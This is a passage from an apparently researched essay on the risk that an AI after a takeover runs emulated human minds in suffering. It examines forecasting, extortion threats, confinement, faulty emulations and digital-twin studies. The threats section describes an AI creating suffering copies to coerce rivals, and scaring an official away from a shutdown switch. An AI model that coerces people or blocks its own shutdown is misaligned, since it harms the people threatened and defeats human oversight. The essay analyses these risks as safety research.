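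An earlier, more general version of this worry dates from 2012, when Alex Altair used the term "computation hazard" on the forum LessWrong for a serious harm that could result simply from running a vast amount of computation. The idea is that a very large computation will probably run many different algorithms, some of which may be harmful to run, for example because they contain people who suffer. A larger computation is therefore more likely to include a harmful algorithm, other things being equal. This is a weak reason to expect human victims in particular, since a search through arbitrary programs might almost never find a human mind. The danger is greater when representing people would serve the computation's purpose, and prediction is the obvious case.

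Those computations might be mundane. Arbital's example is reading the directions on a toaster oven, which involves working out what the writer meant. An AI that had taken over the world would inherit an enormous amount of human software, machinery and records, and might model the people who made them to make sense of them, even if it had no interest in people. But a modern language model can interpret toaster directions without obviously simulating their writer, so this route probably accounts for few detailed models of people.

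Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, debated below the article whether a well-meaning AI could avoid creating such people. Yudkowsky saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because the AI would first need to know which computations humans would count as people. He thought learning this by brute force might involve simulating trillions of versions of himself. Christiano answered that even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would be enough for the AI to avoid the worst offences, and that it could ask about doubtful cases or avoid them.

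Christiano also remarked that an AI able to reason in this way but not motivated to do so would be even more catastrophic for other reasons. An AI that has carried out a misaligned takeover may be like this, and might run models it knew were people. So even if Christiano is right about well-meaning AI, people held by a misaligned one would be safe only if running models of them was not the best way to make the forecast.

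An AI's need to predict people also depends on whether any are still free to act. Predicting humans is valuable while they can still interfere, but an AI at that stage may not yet have the technology to emulate anyone. After a takeover, it would need to predict people only if it left some of them free, made bargains with them, or had questions about their past. If it kept everyone as a paused record, there would be no current behavior to predict.

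### Suffering as a threat

When an AI runs people for experiments or forecasts, their suffering is a by-product, and the AI would lose nothing by using a model that felt nothing if it could do the same job. A threat, however, relies on the suffering itself. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort concessions from an opponent that cares about suffering. More suffering may put more pressure on the opponent, so this use has no obvious upper limit.

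A threat to make emulated people suffer works only against an opponent that has something the AI wants and can't take, cares about the victims, learns of the threat and believes it. After a takeover, humans would have almost nothing left to give up, so the likely targets are a rival AI or an alien civilisation. An AI that had not fully taken over might instead threaten a government that still controlled weapons or data centres, but only if it already had people it could run. Sotala and Gloor warn that an AI built with the simple goal of reducing suffering would be an especially good target, because other superintelligences could coerce it by creating more suffering.

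A simple calculation shows why threats might be attractive. Let B be what the AI gains if the other side gives in, c the cost of carrying out the threat if it refuses, and q the probability that it gives in. If the AI always carries out its threats, threatening is worthwhile when

qB > (1 − q)c, or equivalently q > c/(B + c).

If carrying out the threat takes resources worth a billionth of what the AI stands to gain, a chance of success slightly better than one in a billion is enough to make the threat worthwhile. Greenblatt argued that an AI could spare people because keeping them takes so few resources, but for the same reason it could easily threaten them.

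The calculation leaves out retaliation, and it treats q as fixed when the other side can choose it. If the opponent never gives in and the AI knows this, q is zero and the threat can only leave the AI worse off. The danger comes from uncertainty, because an AI that wrongly expects its opponent to yield may make the threat, be refused, and then carry it out so that the next opponent believes its threats. Giving in isn't safe either, because the AI would have reason to keep the victims for another demand. The AI stops needing them only when it has no more opponents worth threatening, or when none of them will respond to threats.

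The AI might also bluff. An opponent in another star system can't inspect the AI's computers, and might find a recording of an unfeeling model begging for mercy just as convincing as one of a real victim. But the better the opponent is at detecting fakes, the more reason the AI has to use real victims. The ability to verify threats could therefore make matters worse for the people in storage, even though it looks like a defence.

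*Superintelligence 12* lists making someone unsure which of several identical observers they are as another possible reason to simulate people, and cites the philosopher Adam Elga's work on the subject. Suppose an official controls a switch that could shut the AI down. The AI makes 999 emulations of the official, gives each the same view of the official's office, and announces that any copy that reaches for the switch will be in agony. If the official treats all 1,000 possibilities as equally likely, they will conclude that they have a 99.9% chance of being a copy. This gives them a selfish reason to leave the switch alone, so this version of the threat works even on someone who doesn't care about strangers.

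The threat works only on an official who thinks an emulation could be conscious. One who is certain that software can't feel could conclude from any sensation, such as a headache, that they are the original. The threat also requires a record of that particular official, or a model close enough that the official couldn't rule out being it.

Threats depend more on outside conditions than experiments or forecasts do, because they require a suitable opponent. Nobody has evidence about how often such opponents exist. If they do exist, threats have the most potential for extreme suffering of the three uses, because the AI would be trying to cause it.

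### Language models that imitate real people

There is more evidence about prediction. Companies already sell synthetic survey panels made from language models, and one such company raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Some researchers also build "digital twins", language models given information about one real person and told to answer as that person would. Digital twins don't model anyone's neurons. If they predict people well, an AI may have little reason to run emulations for this purpose.

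Park and colleagues ran an early test on 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then put each full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model chose the person's own answer 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were.

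The results were weaker for behaviour. In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the model's errors weren't significantly smaller when it was given the interviews than when it was given basic demographic facts. Of five social science experiments, the simulated participants reproduced the results of the same four as the real participants, but they exaggerated the effects. In one experiment, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations among the humans and 2.97 among the simulations.

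The revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports that models given both interviews and survey answers were 86% as accurate as the participants' own retest. Models given only interviews reached 83%, and those given only demographic facts reached 74%. A two-hour interview about someone's life therefore improved the predictions by nine percentage points over demographic facts alone.

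Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale. They also calculated the correlation between the two sets of answers, which shows whether people who scored higher tended to have twins that scored higher.

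| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about a person made predictions barely more accurate than 14 facts did. The answers did help the twins rank people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.2. The twins' answers were closer to those of the language model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented, and they varied less than human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also too rational and too well informed, and tended to answer factual questions correctly when real participants got them wrong. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro,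 and none raised the correlation above 0.232.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years. They built twins of 500 participants and tested the twins on 183 withheld questions. The best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in Peng's study, probably partly because the withheld questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, while Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies. Adding more personal information improved the predictions, but each addition helped less.

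Other evidence suggests that ordinary writing is a poor source for a twin. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's social media posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently help, and longer extracts didn't steadily reduce the errors. Predictions were worst for people with very high or very low scores. When the researchers supplied a personality profile instead, GPT-4 was fairly good at answering in line with it. It apparently had more trouble inferring someone's personality from their posts than answering as someone with a given personality. These were older models, and a current one might do better.

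A twin may be useful without being very accurate. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) describes an experiment with more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages, in which models wrote replies in the volunteer's style. The judges were people who knew the volunteer and strangers who had only a basic profile. The results suggest that models can pass as the volunteer to strangers. An AI that wanted to impersonate the teacher to someone who had never met her therefore wouldn't need to scan her brain.

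### From survey answers to harder questions

These studies suggest that an AI could make many useful predictions without emulating a brain. It could use a language model and a modest amount of text to forecast the opinions of large groups fairly well and those of individuals moderately well. It would have strong reason to try this before emulation, which is more demanding.

The results of Park's study also give a rough idea of how much more accurate an emulation could be than a language model on simple questions. Suppose each participant had a fixed chance of giving each answer and chose independently each time. If a participant's most likely answer to a question has probability m, they give the same answer twice with probability at least m². Participants repeated 81% of their answers, so even a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would be right at most √0.81, or about 90%,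 of the time, compared with 69% for the language model.

On the same assumptions, a single run of a perfect emulation would match the person only 81% of the time, because the run is another sample of what they might say. To get close to 90%, the AI would have to run several instances and take the most common answer. Five would be enough for someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time, because the majority answer would be the usual one about 99% of the time. An AI predicting survey answers would therefore gain at most 21 percentage points from emulation, using a few short runs per question.

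Nearly all of these tests involve short answers in calm conditions, and researchers can score them because the real person also answered. Nobody has tested whether a twin can predict what someone would do after ten years alone, or how a town would behave if the sky went dark. Peng and colleagues mention, as one attraction of simulated participants, that researchers could use them to study "potentially harmful scenarios without ethical risk". Language models have the least human data to learn from in these situations. An emulation would therefore add most in them, and running one would also be cruellest there.

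The studies also don't show why the twins fall short, and the shrinking benefit of extra data fits two explanations. The text may leave out what distinguishes one person from another, in which case a better language model wouldn't help much but a brain scan might. Or the text may contain that information and the models may use it badly. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe research on Psych-201, a collection of psychological experiments. The research found that training a raw language model to be an assistant makes it match human behaviour less closely. An AI that built its own predictor could skip that training.

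A successful twin wouldn't rule out suffering. Bostrom and Shulman raise the possibility of a digital "method actor", whose internal model of a character suffers while the actor feels no discomfort. Present-day twins give answers so close to the underlying model's own that they may contain very little specific to the person. A twin that could predict the teacher's behaviour through a year of grief might need to represent much more of her, and the concern on Arbital about partial models would apply fully to it.

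### The difference a real record makes

Destroying every brain record would prevent an AI from running full emulations of the people recorded, but it would not prevent mind crime, because an AI can also model people it has never scanned or invent new ones.

For many purposes a record would add little. An AI predicting how the public will react to something needs a good estimate of the average reaction. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer of their twins was about as close to the true human average as a survey of ten people would be. Running more twins would not improve the estimate much, because most of the error comes from biases that the twins share. An AI with access to living people could correct those biases by asking a few hundred of them, without scanning anyone.

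Records are more useful when the AI's target is one particular person, especially an unusual one. A brain may hold memories that its owner never wrote down, and an emulation could act on those memories in situations that no survey covers. Twins are least reliable for people at the extremes, so an AI that had to predict a very stubborn general might have reason to emulate the general's brain.

Emulations could also supply the training data for a model of people in general that takes less computation to run. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur can predict the choices of new participants and generalises to some new tasks. Gathering that much data from living volunteers takes years. An AI with executable records of people could generate as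 much as it needed by repeatedly resetting the same people, and could include experiments that no ethics committee would allow. Once the new model was accurate enough, the AI could stop running the emulations. The suffering would then be intense but limited to the training period, unless new questions kept arising that the new model couldn't answer.

The value of a record for making threats depends on whom the AI is threatening. An alien civilisation that objects to all suffering would be as troubled by invented victims as by real ones. A threat against the teacher's sister works best with an emulation of the teacher that remembers their childhood, because an invented victim would trouble her less.

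## Confinement and faulty running, with evidence from living people

An AI might keep running the teacher even if it had nothing to learn from her and nobody to threaten by hurting her. It might faintly prefer that people continue, or have made a bargain to keep them going, without caring how they fare. It might also care for her by a slightly wrong standard. Without an experiment to finish or an opponent to defeat, the AI would have no obvious point at which to stop.

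### Confinement without an exit

Suppose the AI runs one instance of the teacher in a simulated white room with a bed and a chair. It gives her no company, window or reading material because its only goal is that she continue to exist, and the room meets that goal as well as a pleasant town would. Confinement of this kind requires an AI that specifically prefers people to be running, since an AI that counted a paused record as a continuing person would not need even the room.

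Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something she needs in order to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so B is less vulnerable if she has several independent suppliers, needs the thing less, or rules limit what A may do. The teacher has one supplier for everything, including her next moment of thought, and no rules limit what that supplier may do. Chomanski compares people in this position to very small children, except that they have adult minds and may stay in that position for their whole existence.

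A prisoner on Earth can sometimes refuse food, and will eventually die whatever the prison does. The teacher's simulated body may not need food or grow old. Even if she killed it, a program that restarted her whenever the body model failed would bring her back without anyone deciding to. Sotala and Gloor note that on some theories of rights, suffering violates a person's autonomy if she has "no meaningful option to escape it".

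Ethical rules meant to protect emulations could also trap them in suffering. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, worry that a volunteer might regret the upload and find that ethical rules forbid anyone to turn the emulation off. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes a similar concern from Sandberg that if ethics forbids doctors to withdraw life support from a biological patient, it may also forbid them to switch off an emulation in the same condition, which could leave many emulated "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. An AI that had learned a rule against killing, but little else of human morality, might apply it just as rigidly.

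Nobody knows what would happen to a human mind that ran for centuries. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's psychology ages even though her hardware doesn't, and more than a hundred subjective years without a reset drastically reduces her performance. Bradley and Saad stipulate this decline, but it is plausible for a brain that evolved to last some decades. If the teacher ran for long enough without a reset, she might drift into something like dementia and end up feeling very little. An AI that wanted her to remain recognisably herself would reset her before that happened, which would remove the one natural end to her confinement.

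Sandberg has listed other ways an emulated person's existence might go badly. A summary on MacSurfer includes a monotonous environment, damaged emulations, perpetual hibernation and loss of privacy, and Gizmodo adds destructive editing. These involve very different amounts of suffering. Hibernation involves none while it lasts. The teacher could lose all privacy, because a holder who can read her brain state may be able to read her thoughts, including a wish to die. But a person can live under constant surveillance without being in agony.

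Editing could make confinement better or worse for the teacher. If the AI reduced her need for company, she might be content in the white room. Most people would still think this a terrible thing to do, but if she were content, her confinement would add nothing to a suffering risk. A cruder edit might stop her from complaining or trying to leave without relieving her misery. Emma's attempts to escape become rare as her makers reshape her, but that alone doesn't show which kind of edit they have made.

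Speed can isolate someone even when she has people to talk to. According to the MacSurfer summary, software brains could easily run a million times faster than ours. If the teacher ran that fast, she would wait nearly two subjective years for a reply that took someone at ordinary speed one minute.

### Faults that hurt and faults that leave nobody there

The teacher in the white room has a working mind, but an AI might also run her badly without noticing. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) warns that AI suffering may be entirely unintended and may not look the way people expect.

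Wrong settings for neurons and synapses are the most obvious danger. In the untrained fly model, some synapses were too strong, and activity set off by an odour continued after the odour had gone. A similar fault in a human pain pathway might mean that the pain of a stubbed toe never fades. In living people, damaged nerves can similarly cause lasting pain without a new injury. But if runaway activity spread through the whole cortex, it would resemble a major epileptic seizure, during which people lose consciousness. Settings that left the neurons too inactive would produce something more like a coma.

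The body model can fail as well. The feeling of needing air depends partly on signals about carbon dioxide in the blood. If the model constantly signalled too much carbon dioxide, the teacher might feel that she was suffocating for as long as she ran, and she couldn't die of it. Leaving signals out isn't necessarily safer, since many amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have. But a brain needs signals from the brain stem to stay awake, so an emulation without them might never wake up.

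An AI might also get the measurement it needed from a test and neglect to shut it down. If the test involved a frightening scene, the scene might repeat indefinitely. Exhaustion eventually interrupts terror in a living body, but it would do so in an emulation only if the model included exhaustion. Or the scene might end while the computation continued, and the teacher's brain activity might settle into something like dreamless sleep.

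Finally, errors can accumulate in a record that nobody checks. A few wrong synapse strengths would make no difference. More of them might leave the teacher depressed or deluded while she still talked normally, which is one reason behaviour is a poor test of fidelity. With enough errors, she would stop being a coherent person.

These faults cause suffering only if they are severe enough to hurt but still leave a mind capable of suffering. An AI that started with a crude model and improved it would probably produce faults of this kind before the model became accurate, as Emma's makers do.

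Nobody knows how wide the range is. One argument for pessimism is the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Sotala and Gloor use it to argue that random changes to a society will tend to be bad, because a good society needs many things to go right at once. They also cite research in which bad experiences affected people more strongly than good ones. Applied to a mind, the principle suggests that a random fault is more likely to make someone miserable than blissful. But a coherent mind also needs many things to go right, so the same principle suggests that many faults would leave nobody capable of misery.

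Better neuroscience might not settle this, because comparison with healthy brains does little to explain a mind in an abnormal state. Bradley and Saad also raise the possibility of "alien harms", which humans can't undergo or imagine. Bats presumably have sensations unlike any of ours, so some minds might also suffer in ways we can't. This is a good reason not to declare an abnormal emulation free of suffering, but it doesn't show that such harms are common.

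People already run models of diseased brains without much thought about whether the models could suffer. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 study that simulated the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and noted in passing that virtual interventions do not face the limits that apply to human subjects. That model very probably felt nothing, but the same attitude would be dangerous with a more complete one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, expects the first conscious machines to have all kinds of deficits and to experience them, with nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

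A conscientious laboratory might keep a damaged emulation running longer than an indifferent AI would. Sandberg told Live Science that people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect ones among the field's ethical problems. An AI without such scruples would have a reason to delete damaged emulations while computing power was scarce, but an AI that controlled many stars might leave one running without ever noticing.

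### Care by a nearly right standard

Besides neglect, another danger is that an AI might work hard for the teacher's good but be wrong about what that is. Sotala and Gloor discuss this under Bostrom's term "flawed realization", in which a superintelligence has a goal that mostly matches human values but contains a flaw that drastically changes the outcome.

In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that learned its values from what people have said and defended over the centuries could give a view like this far too much weight. It might also pick up the widespread belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

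In the teacher's case, the AI's flaw might be a conviction that a good human life has to be a natural one. She might wake in a faithful copy of her town, with her friends and her classroom, but also with illness and bereavement. If she asked after two hundred years to be allowed to stop, the AI might refuse, believing this was for her own good. She would then be unable to leave, even though she had company and plenty to do.

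Sotala and Gloor think that small changes to a recipe for utopia could lead to much more suffering than goals completely unlike ours. An AI that cared only about making steel would have little use for people, but one that valued human lives and was mistaken about what makes them good might fill galaxies with them. An AI like this could therefore cause suffering on the scale of a suffering risk far more easily than a forgotten test run could.

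An obvious objection is that an AI this close to human values would also have learned that people hate agony, since few human preferences are more widespread or better documented. The objection is strong against outcomes that involve torture but weaker against lasting, moderate unhappiness, which people have often defended as good for the character. It also assumes that the AI learned much about what people want, whereas Soares expected even a weak preference about humans to be distorted.

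### Prisoners and volunteers in isolation

Prisons provide the closest evidence about confinement, and the findings conflict. *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2011) examined how long-term isolation affects men in Colorado's prisons. According to the Office of Justice Programs, this isolation meant confinement in a single cell for about 23 hours a day, for an indeterminate period that averaged two years.

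*Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* describes a study of 247 men. The researchers expected the isolated men to get worse over the year, faster than men in the general prison population and fastest if they were mentally ill, but none of this happened. The men fell into three groups, and all three improved at first, mostly between the first and second tests. If men improved wherever they were housed, isolation is unlikely to be the reason. They may have been in an unusually bad state when the study began, or answered differently once they were used to the questions.

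The study came from the state's own corrections department, which was worried about lawsuits. Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement* quotes Stuart Grassian, a psychiatrist known for describing the severe effects of isolation, calling the study's approach "fatally flawed". Jamie Fellner, a Human Rights Watch lawyer who sat on the state's advisory board, was surprised by the findings but defended the study as serious research.

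*Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* compares 30 inmates of a US federal penitentiary and reports more distress among the ten who were in confinement as a punishment. A related study found more hostility and obsessive-compulsive symptoms in disciplinary confinement, but no significant difference in depression or anxiety. Groups of ten are very small, and hostile prisoners may be more likely to be sent to punishment cells. In a larger study of confined prisoners, 90 with mental disorders were much more distressed than 85 without, by 1.16 standard deviations, though some of this gap must have existed before they were isolated.

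*Psychosis and self-harm in prison* cites a study of New York City jails between 2010 and 2013 that linked self-harm to solitary confinement. *Public Health and Prisons* connects self-harm and suicide with policies that deepen isolation, including a lack of family visits. These links don't prove that isolation causes self-harm, because distressed prisoners may be more likely to break rules and be put in solitary. If isolation does drive people to hurt themselves, an emulated prisoner might feel the same desperation but be unable to act on it.

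Together, the studies suggest that isolation is very bad for some people, especially those already ill, but that many others get through a year of it without a measurable decline.

In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal studied people who had less to perceive than a prisoner in solitary confinement. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small lighted cubicle, wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs, with breaks for meals and the toilet. Few of the students would stay for more than two or three days. They found it hard to think clearly, and many saw things that weren't there, from simple patterns to whole scenes. People who now pay to float in dark, silent tanks often come out calmer, but their sessions usually last about an hour and they can leave early. An emulation running without a simulated environment would have even less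 to perceive than the McGill students did, and it couldn't leave.

### Awareness that nobody noticed

Surgical patients sometimes become conscious under general anaesthesia. If they have also been given a drug that paralyses their muscles, they may be unable to show it. An emulated person would be in a similar position if their distress never reached any output that could express it.

Estimates of how often patients are aware under general anaesthesia depend on how doctors look for it. A national audit of British and Irish hospitals, published in 2014, counted the patients who reported awareness without being asked, and estimated about one report for every 19,000 general anaesthetics. The rate was about one in 8,000 with paralysing drugs and one in 136,000 without them. When researchers question patients directly after surgery, they usually find one or two cases per thousand.

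Researchers find far more cases of consciousness under anaesthesia if they ask patients during the operation rather than afterwards. In the isolated forearm technique, a tight cuff keeps the paralysing drug out of one arm, so a conscious patient can squeeze the anaesthetist's hand on request. In an international study published in 2017, 12 of 260 patients did so shortly after doctors inserted the breathing tube. Some of them signalled that they were in pain, and hardly any remembered it afterwards.

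About half of the patients in the audit were distressed at the time, and about two-fifths had longer-term psychological harm, although most episodes lasted less than five minutes. Harm was most likely when patients noticed that they were paralysed. Those who understood what was happening, or had someone to reassure them, tended to do better. The teacher might have no explanation and no one to reassure her.

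Doctors have made a similar mistake with brain-injured patients. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described people who were presumed to be in a vegetative state until brain scans revealed that they were much more like patients who are fully conscious but paralysed. The doctors were looking for signs of awareness and knew from their own experience what awareness is like. An AI that wasn't looking for those signs, or had no experience of its own, could more easily overlook a suffering emulation. None of these cases shows that a faulty emulation would be conscious, because all the patients had living brains that had been conscious before.

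### Adapting to locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brain stem. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Most of the patients who have answered surveys do not consider it the living hell that healthy people tend to imagine.

Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French association for patients with locked-in syndrome to rate their lives on a scale from −5 (the worst period they had ever known) to +5 (the best period of their life before the syndrome). Of the 65 people in the final analysis, 47 (72%) rated their lives at zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

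The sample probably overstates how happy patients are. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and the people who skipped the well-being questions had more physical pain than those who answered. The happy share would be 28% if all 103 people missing from the analysis were unhappy, and 89% if they were all happy. Patients also needed a carer's help to answer, which may have discouraged complaints.

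Happy people didn't always want to live longer. Some 58% didn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and only half of the happy group wanted to be resuscitated. But only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more often happy. Bruno and colleagues suggest that people gradually change what they value and that well-being may take a year to settle, but they acknowledge that unhappy patients may have died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports a study in which nearly 75% of 39 patients surveyed in both 2007 and 2013 had a stable or improved quality of life. This gives some support to the idea that patients adapt, although this study, too, could include only those who survived. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of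 Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) notes that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume.

The teacher might adapt in the same way, so an outsider's horror at her situation is weak evidence of how she would feel after ten years in it. But adaptation depends on memory, so if the AI reset her every week, she would never have more than a week to adapt. The AI could also save her after she had adapted and always restart her from that point.

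The French patients also had much that she would lack. Most lived at home and had a partner, more than half had recovered some speech, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. Their answers show that many people can be happy with very little movement when others love and look after them, but not that anyone can be happy alone.

Even with company, people can adapt only so far. Sotala and Gloor cite a review in which people's well-being, on average, never fully recovered from disability, widowhood or divorce. They also describe research that found slum-dwellers in Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son, her marriage and her daily prayer. But the research mainly measured satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with her life and still feel bad much of the time.

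### States that patients judge worse than death

Whether captivity would be worse for the teacher than dying depends partly on what people prefer. Emily Rubin and two colleagues asked 180 seriously ill patients aged 60 or over, hospitalized in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016, to compare various conditions with death. CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, by Rubin, lists the five possible answers: worse than death, neither better nor worse, a little better, somewhat better, or much better.

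The table combines approximate figures from Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) with the low figures in Albert's *Worse than death?* (2016). The last column suggests a rough equivalent for an emulated person.

| Condition | Rated equal to or worse than death | Rough equivalent in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a breathing machine | About 70% | Relying on the holder's hardware |
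| Being unable to get out of bed | About 70% | Having no usable body |
| Being confused all the time | About 60% | Running on faulty settings |
| Needing care around the clock | Over 50% | Depending on the holder for everything |
| Constant moderate pain | Under 15% | A constant error in the body model |
| Being unable to leave home | Under 15% | Comfortable confinement |

These patients dreaded helplessness and confusion much more than moderate pain. If the teacher felt as they did, living in a comfortable simulated house would be far better than death, but permanent confusion might well be worse than death. The comparison is loose because someone on a breathing machine feels the tube, while an emulated person might be unaware of the hardware that runs her.

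Rubin warns against taking the answers literally. Most of the patients weren't in the conditions they were judging, and people often fail to predict how well they will adapt. The patients may also have focused on one feature of a condition and ignored the rest of life. Daily Briefing describes a 2004 study in which most healthy people said they would refuse treatment that would prolong a poor-quality life, while dying people with a poor quality of life almost unanimously said they would accept such treatment, even for a few extra days.

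In *Does context matter?*, people valued more of the possible health states as worse than being dead when researchers added a scenario with three months to live and limited support. The share rose from 15.5% to 32.5% in Australia, from 5.3% to 14.7% in Ireland and from 12.2% to 24.6% in the United Kingdom. If the prospect of poor support has that much effect, surveys of people with good hospitals may understate how bad they would find life with an indifferent AI.

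*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments* cites research in which some people rated a chronic minimally conscious state, in which a patient is slightly aware, as worse than a vegetative state, in which a patient is not aware at all. That fits the fear that a half-working emulation would be worse than a failed one. The article adds that someone who calls a state worse than death may not mean that patients in it should die.

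The strongest evidence that some lives are worse than death comes from people who are living them. Several countries allow voluntary euthanasia, and Sotala and Gloor treat the decision to use it as confirmation that some lives are worse than death, at least in the judgement of those who choose it. But those people have a way to end their lives, which a confined emulation would lack. Hospital surveys also can't measure how much worse than death a life can be, since Rubin's scale had three answers for better than death and only one for worse.

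### How far the comparisons reach

These studies cover the milder end of what an AI could do, because nobody in them faced every deprivation at once. The prisoners had bodies, and most could expect to get out. The McGill students could leave when they liked, and the locked-in patients had carers. No ethics committee would approve an experiment that combined permanent isolation, almost no sensation and no way out, so nobody can say how a person would respond to those conditions.

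In other respects the teacher could be much better off than a prisoner. The AI could pause her at the first sign of distress, or give her what Sandberg calls virtual painkillers. It could also remove her capacity for pain, although Bradley and Saad expect that disabling an emulation's pain centre would probably impair how it functions.

Pleasant surroundings would take little extra computing power. If her brain took 20,000 of today's AI chips and a detailed virtual town took another hundred, the town would increase the total by less than 1%, and thousands of people could share it. They would also be company for one another, which would take no extra computing power if the AI was running them anyway.

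Poor conditions in a human prison can result from crowding or a tight budget, but an AI running the teacher would rarely face such limits. If she ended up in the white room, it would probably be because the AI didn't care about her welfare or had misunderstood it. Even slight concern for her welfare could therefore greatly improve her life, as long as the AI understood what she needed and checked that she was getting it.

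## Calculating how much suffering copies, resets and speed would add

Whether people kept as records would suffer on the scale of a suffering risk depends on how many instances an AI runs, how fast, for how long, and how badly those instances fare. A rough total is

S = N × r × T × f × I.

N is the number of instances, and r is their speed relative to real time, so an instance with r = 10 lives ten subjective years per calendar year. T is the number of calendar years they run, f is the share of their subjective time spent suffering, and I is the average intensity of that suffering. Suppose one instance of the teacher runs at ten times real speed for five years and is in pain for a fifth of the time. She lives through 50 subjective years, ten of them in pain. The intensity I determines how much each painful year counts.

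N, r and T depend on the AI's hardware and choices. Raising one leaves less computing for the others, since a thousand instances at normal speed need about as much computing as one instance at a thousand times that speed. The share f depends on psychology and on where one draws the line between discomfort and suffering.

Intensity is mostly a moral judgement. It has no agreed unit, and multiplying by it assumes that enough mild pain adds up to agony. Sotala and Gloor describe a widespread intuition that minor pains can never add up to something worse than an instant of torture. Anyone who shares that intuition should keep a separate total for extreme suffering. Counting copies and adjusting for speed also involve moral judgement, since people disagree about whether identical instances count separately and whether a subjective year run at high speed counts as a full year.

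### Eight billion people compared with human history

If an AI ran one copy of each of the eight billion people now alive in real time, together they would live eight billion subjective years per calendar year. At a thousand times that speed, they would live eight trillion.

For comparison, about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* In *The scope of human experience*, Fabiano and Clare (2023) multiplied the Bureau's births in each period by an estimate of life expectancy at the time. For example, the 46 billion people born between 8000 BC and AD 1 lived about 26 years on average, a total of 1.2 trillion years. The total for all of history is 3.7 trillion life-years, an average of 31 years per person.

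That total is probably too high. In a population that hardly grows, the annual birth rate is one divided by life expectancy, so the Bureau's rate of 80 births per 1,000 people before AD 1 implies a life expectancy of about 12 years. Fabiano and Clare considered this implausibly short and used longer lifespans, but they kept the Bureau's number of births, which only makes sense if lives were short. Their total also includes years that people now alive have yet to live. With the Bureau's lifespans, they got 2.5 trillion years.

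Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) found no documented population with lives that short over a sustained period, so it makes a new estimate of 66 billion births. Dividing those births by the birth rate in each period gives about 1.8 trillion years lived so far. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The funnel of human experience* (2018) estimates 1.65 trillion.

| Estimate of all human life-years | Total | Time to pass it at real speed | Time to pass it at 1,000 times real speed |
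|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano and Clare | 3.7 trillion | 460 years | 168 days |
| The same, with the Bureau's lifespans | 2.5 trillion | 310 years | 114 days |
| Calculated from Random Lives | 1.8 trillion | 225 years | 82 days |
| Eukaryote Writes Blog | 1.65 trillion | 205 years | 75 days |

The disagreement about history changes the answer by a factor of about two, whereas the AI's choice of speed changes it by a thousand.

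These times compare years of life rather than amounts of suffering. If past humans suffered for a tenth of their lives and the emulated people suffered constantly, at the same average intensity, their suffering would pass that of all past humans in a tenth of the time. On the highest estimate of human life-years, that would take 46 years at real speed or 17 days at the higher speed. But an s-risk has to vastly exceed past suffering. If "vastly" means a thousandfold, it would take 46,000 years at real speed or 46 years at the higher speed.

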